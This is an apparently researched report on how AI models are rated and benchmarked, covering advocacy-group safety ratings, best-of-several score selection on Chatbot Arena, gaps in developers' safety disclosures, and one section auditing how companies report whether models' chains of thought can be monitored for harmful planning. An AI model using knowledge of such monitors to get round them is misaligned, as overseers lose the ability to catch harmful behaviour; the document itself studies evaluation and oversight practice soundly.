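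Some of Common Sense Media's assessments cover a use rather than a product. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), the group worked with a Stanford laboratory to test how four major chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handled conversations with teenagers about mental health. It gave the whole use a single rating, "Unacceptable". CSBA's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren’t good for addressing teens’ mental health* explains that the rating combines how likely a harmful event is with how serious it would be. The headline of Common Sense Media's press release called major AI chatbots unsafe for this purpose without naming a best or worst one.

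This makes sense if every product falls below the minimum. A parent who reads that one chatbot is the best of four for a suicidal teenager may well take that as permission, even though the group advised that teenagers not use any of them for this. But the company with the best result gets no credit for it and has less reason to improve further. Readers also can't tell from the rating how far apart the four results were.

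Common Sense Media has criticized other products by name. On 27 January 2026, one day before the ADL released its Index, it published a review titled "Grok AI Chatbot Not Safe for Teens" (Common Sense Media announcements). In April 2025, its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) said that nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots (programs designed to act as a friend or partner) such as Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. CCDH has also published studies of single products, including *Fake Friend*, a study of ChatGPT that Better Internet for Kids (2026) lists among its resources. A study of one product can go into more depth than a comparison of ten, but it doesn't show whether rival products are any better.

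The companies sometimes dispute the ratings. When Common Sense Media rated Gemini "High Risk" for children and teenagers, Google acknowledged that some replies had failed and said it had added safeguards. It also suggested that the group might have tested features that under-18s cannot use, and said it could not review the prompts, according to *Google Gemini rated high risk for kids and teens*. Google has an obvious interest in casting doubt on the rating, but its point about the prompts is fair. If the tester keeps them private, nobody else can check whether the failures came from realistic questions. Publishing them, however, would let developers train on them.

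### Should a group name the best, the worst, everyone or no one?

The argument for praising the best models, as the ADL did, is that it makes poor scores harder to excuse. Ahmed made this argument about CCDH's results and called it his "most damning conclusion", Rappler reported. He said Claude had recognised the risk and discouraged the attacker, so the technology to prevent the harm exists and other companies lack the will to use it. Unlike the ADL, he used the best result to accuse the other companies. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, gave LBC the simpler reason that families should be able to see which models refuse almost everything.

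But a company can turn such praise into advertising. An expert on the Future of Life Institute panel warned of "safety-washing", in which companies sell their product as safer than the alternatives even though the products differ only marginally on the largest risks. The danger is greatest when a group publishes a ranking without an absolute standard.

Naming the worst is most useful to people who already use that product, and it puts pressure on the company with the most to fix. But when the tests cover deliberate misuse, it can also help someone planning an attack, who can learn from CCDH's findings which chatbot never refused. When a stranger has removed the safeguards from a downloaded model, as in the worst cases Tech Against Terrorism found, there may be no company to pressure, and Hadley's point was that nobody can tell families which copies these are.

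A full ranking serves the most readers, because parents, buyers and legislators can each take out what they need. It also limits the damage from a slanted headline. Journalists could report Grok's last place in the ADL Index because the ADL had printed it in the full report. The main drawback of a ranking is that it makes tiny differences look meaningful. Z.ai is fifth in the AI Safety Index with a score of 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud is sixth with 0.87. The forum post *Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* cites an IEEE Spectrum quote from Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that the purpose of the 2024 edition was "not to shame anybody". Publishing every grade still shames the lowest-ranked companies to some extent, but it applies the same rule to every company.

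The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading companies' models, has often published results without naming the models. In May 2024, it reported on five models that it identified only by colours. The best argument for anonymity is that companies may cooperate more with a tester that promises not to embarrass them, which matters if it needs their permission to examine unreleased models. The tester can still tell the public how well current safeguards hold up in general. Anonymity also avoids pointing attackers to the weakest model. But buyers can do almost nothing with the results, and the developer of the worst model escapes public pressure while the other developers are suspected too. A group that can test chatbots through ordinary accounts, as CCDH did, has much less need to promise anonymity.

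The three groups with the most to compare differ in what they disclose as well as in whom they name.

| | Future of Life Institute | CCDH (*Killer Apps*) | Common Sense Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the best? | Yes, in the first key finding | Yes, after the count and the worst | No ranking, and no winner in the mental-health headline |
| Names the worst? | Yes, in the third key finding | Yes, directly after the count | Yes, in single-product reviews such as Grok's |
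| Publishes every score? | Yes for companies and domains, but individual experts' grades are confidential | Gives percentages for individual chatbots | Gives a risk level per product or per use |
| Explains whom it left out? | Yes, with selection rules and a dated leaderboard | Chose ten popular chatbots | Describes the types of product it reviews |
| Lets companies reply first? | Surveys them for evidence, but describes no preview of the grades | CNN gave all ten companies the findings | Google said it could not review the prompts |
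| Discloses money or other ties? | Says its panel has no conflicts of interest | Says public support keeps it independent | Thanks the sponsors of its AI work |

The institute explains its choice of companies in the most detail. It considered which companies had highly ranked models on the Arena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena) on 11 April 2026 and which were still investing in new models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It disclosed that it kept DeepSeek even though the company no longer had a model in the top ten.

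All three groups also campaign, which isn't obvious from their ratings. The Future of Life Institute works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and CCDH lobbies lawmakers. Common Sense Media urges Americans to defend state laws on children and AI, and in January 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI, whose products it rates. These aims and ties are a reason to prefer groups that publish enough of their method for someone with different aims to check it, though none of this makes a score wrong.

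### Academic papers that test old models and describe "AI"

Developers tend to show their newest model under good conditions, while academic papers often test an older or weaker model with basic settings and then draw conclusions about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit first posted in May and revised in September, measured how common this is in academic papers.

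The researchers searched a large index of scholarly work for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026 and got 112,303 results. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, coding or education. The researchers used an AI model to extract the models tested and the conclusions from each paper's title and abstract, and they checked a sample by hand.

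To measure how far behind a paper was, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper they took the most capable model it had tested and subtracted that model's score from the score of the best model available at the time:

gap = score of the best available model − score of the best model tested

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers where it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In early 2026, a paper's best model was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

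The size of the gap is quite uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave a date. For the others, they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. If they assumed no delay, the median gap rose to 14.84 points, and if they assumed a year, it fell to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and had tested a model with a score, it was 3.52 points, but researchers who record dates may be more careful in other ways, so that figure may not hold for other papers. Papers lagged behind the best models under every assumption, but the lag could defensibly be put at either about a third of a generation or a whole one.

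The lag is more misleading because many abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than the models tested. The audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts did this, and the odds rose by about 23% a year. Papers also mostly omitted details that would warn the reader. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, and it can change the results a great deal. Among papers that tested such a model, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether the mode was on.

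To illustrate how these weaknesses could add up, the researchers started from a score of 80.8% on a coding benchmark and estimated that nine downgrades, such as an older model and no tools, would reduce it to 9.9%. The estimate is rough because they had directly measured only three of the nine steps, and each of those steps also involved a change of model.

Relatively few papers had every problem at once. The researchers counted a paper as a triple failure if it met all of these conditions:

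- Its best model was at least 12 points behind.
- It used a basic setup when a better one was available, or did not report important settings.
- It drew a conclusion about AI in general without comparing the model with a human.

By this strict definition, 8.9% of the 8,921 papers they could judge in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning failed. The figure rose to 36.8% when either the general conclusion or the missing comparison was enough to meet the last condition.

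The audit found no evidence that academics pick weak models to make AI look bad. Papers with negative conclusions had tested models about as close to the frontier as papers with positive ones (the difference was 0.29 points, well within the margin of error). The use of weaker models therefore doesn't look like selective publication. Slow publication and the cost of the best models could explain it instead, but the audit tested neither explanation. It also didn't rerun any of the studies, so it can't show how many of their conclusions a newer model would overturn.

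The audit concerns skill, and its results don't apply directly to safety. A newer model may refuse harmful requests that last year's model accepted, in which case an outdated paper makes AI look more dangerous than it is. The newer model may also be able to give dangerous help that the older one could not, which would make the paper falsely reassuring. Readers who see "AI chatbots do X" in an abstract should ask which model the researchers tested, when, and with what settings, just as they should for a company's best score.

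Gringras and Salahshoor listed six papers as good examples. They had committed in their preregistration to singling out no paper as a bad one, explaining that they were criticizing the field's norms and incentives. The ADL's press release took a similar approach. But Gringras and Salahshoor decided to name only good examples before they knew which papers would turn out worst, and readers can look up individual papers in the online tool that accompanies their audit.

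## How far can choosing among variants and settings raise a score?

The gain from reporting only the best of several variants depends on how many the developer tests and how much their scores vary. On Chatbot Arena, luck alone can add 10 to 20 points, enough to move a model up several places. Choosing among benchmarks works similarly, and changing a test setting can move a score much further.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

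Suppose a model's true score is 1,200 and each test comes out either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal chance. A developer that tests once will report 1,200 on average. If it tests twice and reports the higher score, it will report 1,190 only when both tests come out low, which happens one time in four. Its average reported score is therefore (0.75 × 1,210) + (0.25 × 1,190) = 1,205, which is 5 points above the model's true score.

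Real errors come in all sizes and usually follow a bell curve. Suppose that N equally good variants share a true score, and that their measured scores have the same standard error (the typical size of a measurement's error). Then:

expected best score = true score + standard error × m(N)

Here m(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two and 1.54 for ten.

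Singh and colleagues prove in an appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the best of several scores is higher on average than a single score, even if scores don't follow a bell curve. Let F(x) be the chance that a single score is at most x. The best of N independent scores is at most x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. So the best score is more likely than a single score to exceed x, and its average is higher unless the test has no random variation.

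The table shows the average gain for equally good variants. On Chatbot Arena, a standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes, and one of 6.3 points to 3,000 votes.

| Variants tested | Gain with a standard error of 10 | Gain with a standard error of 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 11.8 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 14.3 |

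Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. In the middle column, a second variant adds 5.6 points, while going from 27 to 50 variants adds only 2.5.

What these points mean depends on the leaderboard. Chatbot Arena turns visitors' votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that also rates players in sports and online games. The chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

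chance that the higher-scoring model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. A 20-point difference in quality is therefore small, but it can still change the ranking. If scores have a standard error of 10 points, a developer that tests ten variants and publishes only the best score will on average score about 5 points higher than a rival that tests one model, even if every variant is truly 10 points worse than the rival's model.

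### Luck fades with new votes, but real differences remain

Variants are rarely identical, since a developer may have trained them on different data or tuned them to write in different styles. Some are therefore better than others at winning votes. A developer that picks the highest score selects for both luck and real quality, which have very different consequences.

Singh and colleagues estimate how much a developer gains by choosing the best-scoring of 50 variants, each tested with 3,000 votes. They put the gain at 17.7 points if the variants are identical, and at about 56 if the variants' true scores also differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their approximate formula somewhat overestimates the gain for 50 variants, and the exact averages are about 14 and 47 points.

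Only about 4 of those 47 points are luck. The other 43 come from the chosen variant being better than the average variant at winning votes. The noise has a variance of about 40 (6.3 squared) and the true scores have a variance of 400 (20 squared), so noise makes up 9% of the total variance and accounts for 9% of the gain.

New votes will remove the 4 points, because the chosen variant is no more likely than the others to be lucky again. They won't remove the 43 points, which is fair if the developer releases the variant that earned them, since choosing the best model is a normal part of development. The 43 points mislead the public only if the developer releases a different variant, or if readers treat winning votes on one website as proof of general quality.

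### Twenty-seven variants from Meta

To measure private testing, Singh and colleagues sampled 5,864 Chatbot Arena contests between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. Many of the replies named a developer. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7 on the main leaderboard, and no academic laboratory had any.

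This method can misidentify a model's maker. Some experimental models from the leaderboard's own organisers replied that OpenAI or Google had trained them. The researchers also couldn't identify the makers of 14 private models. Meta may not have picked a single best model from all 27 variants, because it released more than one Llama 4 model and some variants may have been candidates for different releases.

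The researchers could not see the private variants' scores, so they simulated the effect. In the revised version of the paper, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the same version still gives an older figure of about 100 points for ten variants. A 50-point gain from 20 variants implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is more than four times the noise from 3,000 votes, so nearly all of the simulated gain comes from the assumption that the variants really differ.

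They also ran two small tests on the live leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% ranges, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time, so ordinary luck could explain the gap. But a developer that could hide the lower score and publish only the 1069 would gain 8.5 points over the average of the two.

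The other test compared two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which the developer had considered good enough to release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. This 38-point gap probably reflects some real difference, though the ranges still overlap slightly. These results show that selection can change a ranking, but with only two variants in each test, they don't show how much Meta gained from its 27 variants.

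Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say their study began when one of their models seemed to be getting too few contests. The leaderboard's organisers also have an interest in defending it, so the arithmetic is better evidence than either side's motives.

### What the leaderboard's organisers replied

The organisers accepted some of the recommendations but disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the variance in the simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to the leaderboard's data. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fell towards zero as new votes came in. LMArena also said the difference between the two identical models was within normal noise, citing their overlapping ranges.

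A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains why the estimates are so far apart. It criticises an early version of the simulation for mixing real differences between variants with luck, and argues that the real differences are not a problem because a benchmark is partly meant to help developers find their best model. The two sides nearly agree on identical variants, for which LMArena's figure is 11 points and Singh and colleagues' approximation is 17.7. The exact average for bell-curve errors is 14.

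So LMArena is right that luck doesn't explain a gain of 50 or 100 points, and that new votes shrink a gain that came from luck. How fast it shrinks depends on whether LMArena still counts the old votes. If a model gained 13 points by luck from its first 3,000 votes, pooling those with 3,000 new votes would leave about half of the gain, while counting only the new votes would leave none.

LMArena's answer on disclosure is weaker. It first responded to the paper by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, which stops companies from simply reporting their highest score. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, replied in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that a company can still test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the rest unpublished. He wanted a footnote beside each top model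 giving the number of variants tested and their scores. If all 27 variants had scored well, the developer would have a strong family of models, whereas one high score and 26 mediocre ones would suggest that it had found what voters on this site like.

LMArena also denied that it favoured large companies. It said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. LMArena's account is compatible with what the researchers saw, because a policy can be open to everyone even if only a few companies know about it or have 27 variants to test.

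The leaderboard, now called simply Arena, has since tightened some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy it updated on 30 April 2026:

- Developers may still test several variants anonymously, and Arena gives them the results in private.
- A developer may withdraw an unreleased model during testing. It can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun.
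- If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.
- A developer that wants a score published shortly before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

The preliminary label addresses the effect of luck on scores. In 2025, LMArena planned to apply it only to developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, but the current rule has no such threshold. The label matters most for models with few votes. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes. At that minimum, the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would start out about 22 points too high. The policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough.

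The written confirmation deals with companies that would publish one model's score and release another. But Arena still doesn't require developers to disclose how many variants they tested or how the others scored. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants to, for example, three at a time. The policy contains neither rule.

Private testing also gives developers a benefit that new votes can't remove. Arena shares the conversations with the developer, so a company with more variants collects more examples of what Arena's voters ask. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, going from one variant to three raised their share of prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also trained a model with and without data from the leaderboard and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark they chose because its results closely track the leaderboard's. The model's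 win rate was 23.5% without the data and 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mix, while it improved little on other tasks. LMArena answers that a fixed test without human voters can't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. That is a fair objection to applying the 49.9% figure to the leaderboard, but it isn't a reason to think the extra data would be useless there.

### Llama 4 and the model people could download

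When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model entered the leaderboard in second place. Malik (2025), in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*, pointed out that the version tested was an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, not the model Meta had released. Within days the leaderboard's organisers added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

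Luck can't plausibly explain a fall of 30 places. In the tests with the Aya models, a gap of 17 points spanned four other models and a gap of 38 points spanned nine. If models were spaced about as closely higher up the table, 30 places would be roughly 100 points. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain only about 13 points by luck, so most of the difference must have come from the tuning. The Decoder cautioned that scores on the leaderboard were often very close and that the ranking had other oddities, such as an older Qwen model standing above two widely used Claude models. The released Maverick was therefore not necessarily a bad model despite ranking 32nd, but people could learn almost nothing about it from the second-place ranking.

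Meta partly disclosed the variant, as the name on the leaderboard ended in "Experimental". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. It also reports, however, that Meta gave no indication that the result did not apply to the freely available model. When The Verge asked about the variant, Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of variants. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's organisers wrote that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected and should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters.

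Meta denied a separate accusation, spread in online rumours, that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its vice-president for generative AI, called the claim "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. He could be right about that even though the leaderboard score came from an unreleased variant.

Yann LeCun's remark about different models for different benchmarks, mentioned earlier, comes from a Financial Times interview reported in January 2026, in which he also said that the results "were fudged a little bit". His senior position at Meta gives his account some weight, but he was leaving after disagreements with the company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama,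 so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. Fortune (2026) gives his account some support, reporting that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise scores on particular benchmarks.

Using a different variant for each benchmark raises scores more than choosing a single winner. Suppose a developer has five equally good variants and tests them on ten benchmarks, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If it reports all ten scores from the variant with the best average, those scores will be about 0.7 points too high on average, because good and bad luck largely cancel out across ten tests. If it reports the best score any variant achieved on each benchmark, the scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Specialised variants would widen the gap, because they are really better at their own tests and probably worse at others.

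### Picking three benchmarks out of ten

A developer with only one variant can still choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose its model is as good as a rival's, so it has an even chance of scoring higher on any one test. It runs ten independent tests and plans to advertise three wins. There are 1,024 equally likely patterns of wins and losses, and 56 contain fewer than three wins (one with none, ten with one and 45 with two). The developer will therefore have at least three wins in 968 of the 1,024 patterns, or 94.5% of the time.

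A model with an even chance of beating its rival on each benchmark would win three out of three named in advance only 12.5% of the time. A reader who sees "beats its rival on three benchmarks" can't tell whether the developer named the three in advance or picked them from ten after seeing the results. Even a worse model, with a 30% chance of winning each test, would win at least three of ten about 62% of the time.

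The three wins can also look convincing. If the gap between two equally good models varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 3 points, the developer's best three results out of ten will average a lead of about 3.2 points. The rival could run the same ten tests and advertise a similar lead on three others.

Real benchmarks aren't independent. A model that does well on one mathematics test usually does well on the next, which makes selection less effective. If all ten tests always agreed, the developer would have three wins to report only half of the time. But developers can choose from far more than ten benchmarks, covering skills as different as writing code, answering medical questions and describing pictures. A developer whose model only equals its rival needs favourable results on just a few of them.

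### One model with two scores

Changing a test setting can affect a score more than luck does, and more testing won't remove that effect. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a version that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working text.

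Both numbers are accurate, but they measure different things. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison because other developers' models run with the same software. The 99.9% better shows what Astra can do with tools built for it, which is useful to someone who would use it that way. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score from the standard software would be misleading. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark fits only the higher figure. The foundation published and labelled both scores, so this was not selective publication, but a reader who saw only the 99.9% could not tell that the software accounted for 37 points of it.

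In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that the figures were not robust. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Anyone who quoted only the longest of the three, without the warning, would be selecting results in the same way as a developer that reports its best variant.

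The number of attempts is a simpler setting with a large effect. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five. Both percentages are useful if the developer says which it is reporting. A programmer who can run the code and discard the failures may care about the 83%, while the 30% is more relevant to someone who needs the first answer to be right.

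### What carries over to safety scores

ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons measure skill, and Arena measures which reply visitors prefer, so none of these cases involved a safety benchmark. A high Arena score isn't evidence that a model refuses dangerous requests, and the Llama 4 case doesn't show that Meta or anyone else selected among safety results in the same way.

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests, except that a developer would want to report the lowest failure rate instead of the highest score. Suppose ten variants each give harmful replies to 5% of prompts in the long run, and the developer tests each one on its own random set of 200 prompts. The lowest failure rate among the ten will average about 2.8%. The developer could truthfully report that its model failed on fewer than 3% of prompts, even though users would get harmful replies to 5% of similar prompts.

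This luck is harder to remove than luck on Arena, where visitors keep voting and a score that was too high tends to fall. A safety score in a model report usually stays as it was at release unless somebody repeats the test. Running the same prompts again would help only in part, since the chosen variant may have done well because those prompts happened to suit it. New prompts would be a better check.

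Real differences between variants matter at least as much for safety. The public benefits if a developer tests ten variants and releases the safest, but gets a false assurance if the developer publishes the safest variant's score and releases a more popular one. This false assurance is very hard to notice. Thousands of people could compare the two versions of Maverick by chatting with them, but few would notice a difference in rare safety failures.

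Allowing more attempts can make a model look less safe. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request 2% of the time, a test with one attempt will make it look fairly safe. Someone who sends the request 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting the answer at least once, if the replies are independent. The 2% rate is a reasonable guide to the risk that a person gets the answer by accident. To judge the risk of deliberate misuse, a reader needs the rate after many attempts and needs to know whether the developer tested the model with its safeguards on or off.

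## Which safety results are missing from developers' own reports?

Developers almost always publish capability scores for a new model, but they much less often publish results on bias, on how well their safeguards work, or on models they decided not to release. Several research groups have counted these gaps, but it is rarely clear from a count why a result is missing. The developer may never have run the test, may have run it and withheld the result, or may have published the result elsewhere, such as in a research paper. Only withholding a result because it is bad counts as selective publication.

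### How often developers report safety scores

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), found that almost all leading developers report results on skill benchmarks such as MMLU and SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. Reporting on "responsible AI" benchmarks, which cover safety, fairness, privacy and similar qualities, "remains sparse". According to AI News, most entries in HAI's table of these benchmarks are empty. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of them, and GPT-5.2 was the only one with a score on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model gives useful answers to harmful requests.

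That table tracks only particular public benchmarks, so a developer that ran only its own safety tests would have an empty entry. Many developers do run their own. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that seven publish numerical safety results, while Mistral and DeepSeek do not. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives a score for each of several categories of unsafe reply. Developers can therefore publish many safety numbers and still have empty entries in the table. When they don't use the same benchmarks as their rivals, buyers can't compare the results.

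*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclosed about their main models. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers independently scored each indicator, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores.

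| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of skill tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests run before release, published at release | 4 |
| Results on how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Enough code and prompts for others to repeat its skill tests | 2 |
| Enough code and prompts for others to repeat its risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

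The four companies that published risk results at release were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google and Meta were not among them.

The average score on this index fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, and the co-chairs of the Stanford HAI report write that leading developers "are disclosing less". The fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, made some of the standards stricter and assessed a different set of companies. The 17-point drop therefore doesn't measure how much safety reporting declined, and the counts for 2025 are more reliable than the trend. Some companies did disclose less, such as AI21 Labs, which reported its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

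### Bias, privacy and other social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the work of people who label data or moderate content. It does not cover dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. It scores 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely from third parties. Each source got 0 on a topic for no reported evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand it properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations 2.62.

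Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They included developers' reports regardless of what they covered, so a report that ignored privacy scored 0 on privacy. They found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each topic, so a paper with nothing on privacy would not have turned up in the privacy search. The third-party average of 2.62 shows that outsiders who test a topic usually describe their results well, but it doesn't show that outsiders test every topic for every model. The developers' average of 0.72 is more useful because it reflects what a reader would find in a typical report.

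Comparing successive models from the same company gives better evidence of a decline. Meta scored 3 on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but no higher than 1 for any of the four later Llama models in the study. Across all developers, the average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. The overall trend on bias is less clear, because the average of 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025 was the highest since early 2023 but came from only 11 models.

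The rarest topic was the work of data labellers and moderators, which appeared in about 12% of developers' reports. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap, because only the developer knows how many of these workers it hired, in which countries, and to do what. Bias is easier to check from outside, since anyone with an account can test a chatbot for it.

### Scores that readers can't match to a model

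A developer may publish a safety score without saying which version of the model it tested. This was Abraham and Bucknall's main concern, because companies can change a model's instructions, its filters or the model itself while keeping the same name. All nine companies in their study offer programmers numbered or dated versions, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the safety report.

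Even a detailed report can leave it unclear which version of a model was tested. OpenAI published GPT-5 scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but programmers use dated versions, such as the one from 7 August 2025, and the report doesn't identify which of these OpenAI tested. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, so a safety score listed under that name could easily have been for a model no longer in use.

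One researcher scored the companies and a co-author then checked the evidence, which is less reliable than two people scoring independently. The study shows that an outsider relying on public information couldn't tell whether a company had tested a safe model and served a more dangerous one. It doesn't show that any company did this. Outsiders could check by retesting the model, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

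### Reports on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning

Developers check a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, for signs that the model is planning something harmful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about chains of thought up to mid-October 2026 and gave all three the same marks.

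| Subject of the disclosure | Question it answers | Mark for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the reasoning and the model's design | Can others check that the model still needs to reason in text? | Partial |
| Legibility | Can a person follow the text? | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect how the model reached its answer? | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitoring system? | Partial |
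| Uplift | How much does reading the reasoning help, compared with seeing only the model's actions? | Full |

Some companies with identical marks differed in what they tested or how they reported it. Google measured legibility on the scale that Davies and Bearman recommend, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). But it doesn't regularly include faithfulness tests in its safety reports, though its researchers have written about faithfulness in separate papers. A "partial" mark could mean that a company had tested only one kind of task, given a summary instead of the raw data, or put the result in a research paper.

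Companies can receive full marks and still not be comparable. All three disclosed how much reading the reasoning helps, but they used different tasks, conditions and measures. Davies and Bearman also chose the five subjects from a list of 21, and a different choice might have shown larger differences between the companies.

### Untested, withheld or published elsewhere?

These studies differ in how far they can explain a missing result.

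| Evidence | What it reveals about a missing result |
|---|---|
| AI Index benchmark table | Very little, since the developer may have published results from a different test |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Publication elsewhere is unlikely, because the researchers searched widely and let companies correct them |
| *Silent Updates* | Publication elsewhere is unlikely, because the researchers looked for counterexamples wherever all nine companies scored zero |
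| Chain-of-thought audit | Some results were published elsewhere, in research papers |
| A company's own statement | It can confirm that a test took place |

None of the counts can separate a test that a developer never ran from one whose result it withheld.

In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, one person at a for-profit developer said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". That would mean many results are missing because nobody ran the tests. Another interviewee said that companies don't want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything". This sounds more like withholding, but a company that expects an embarrassing number may also avoid calculating it. The interviews were anonymous and the researchers didn't intend them to be representative, so they can't show which explanation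 is more common.

A developer could show which safety results are missing from its report by listing the tests it ran but did not publish. Reporting standards such as STREAM and Evaluation Cards could provide a place for that list.

### Results before and after safeguards

Some reports are misleading because they give safety results only for the model without safeguards (pre-mitigation) or only for the model with them (post-mitigation). Attackers might get past safeguards by using a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat them), retraining the model or stealing it.

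If a developer reports only that its model answered 2% of requests for help with chemical weapons, readers can't tell whether a successful jailbreak would produce expert instructions or useless ones. If it instead reports only that a version without safeguards answered 70% of difficult chemistry questions correctly, readers can't tell whether the released model would provide such information to an attacker 2% of the time or 60%.

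Refusals can also be mistaken for ignorance. If a model refuses most of the questions on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the developer counts every refusal as a wrong answer, the model will get a low score even if it knows the answers. A reader could take the low score as evidence that the model would be harmless without its safeguards.

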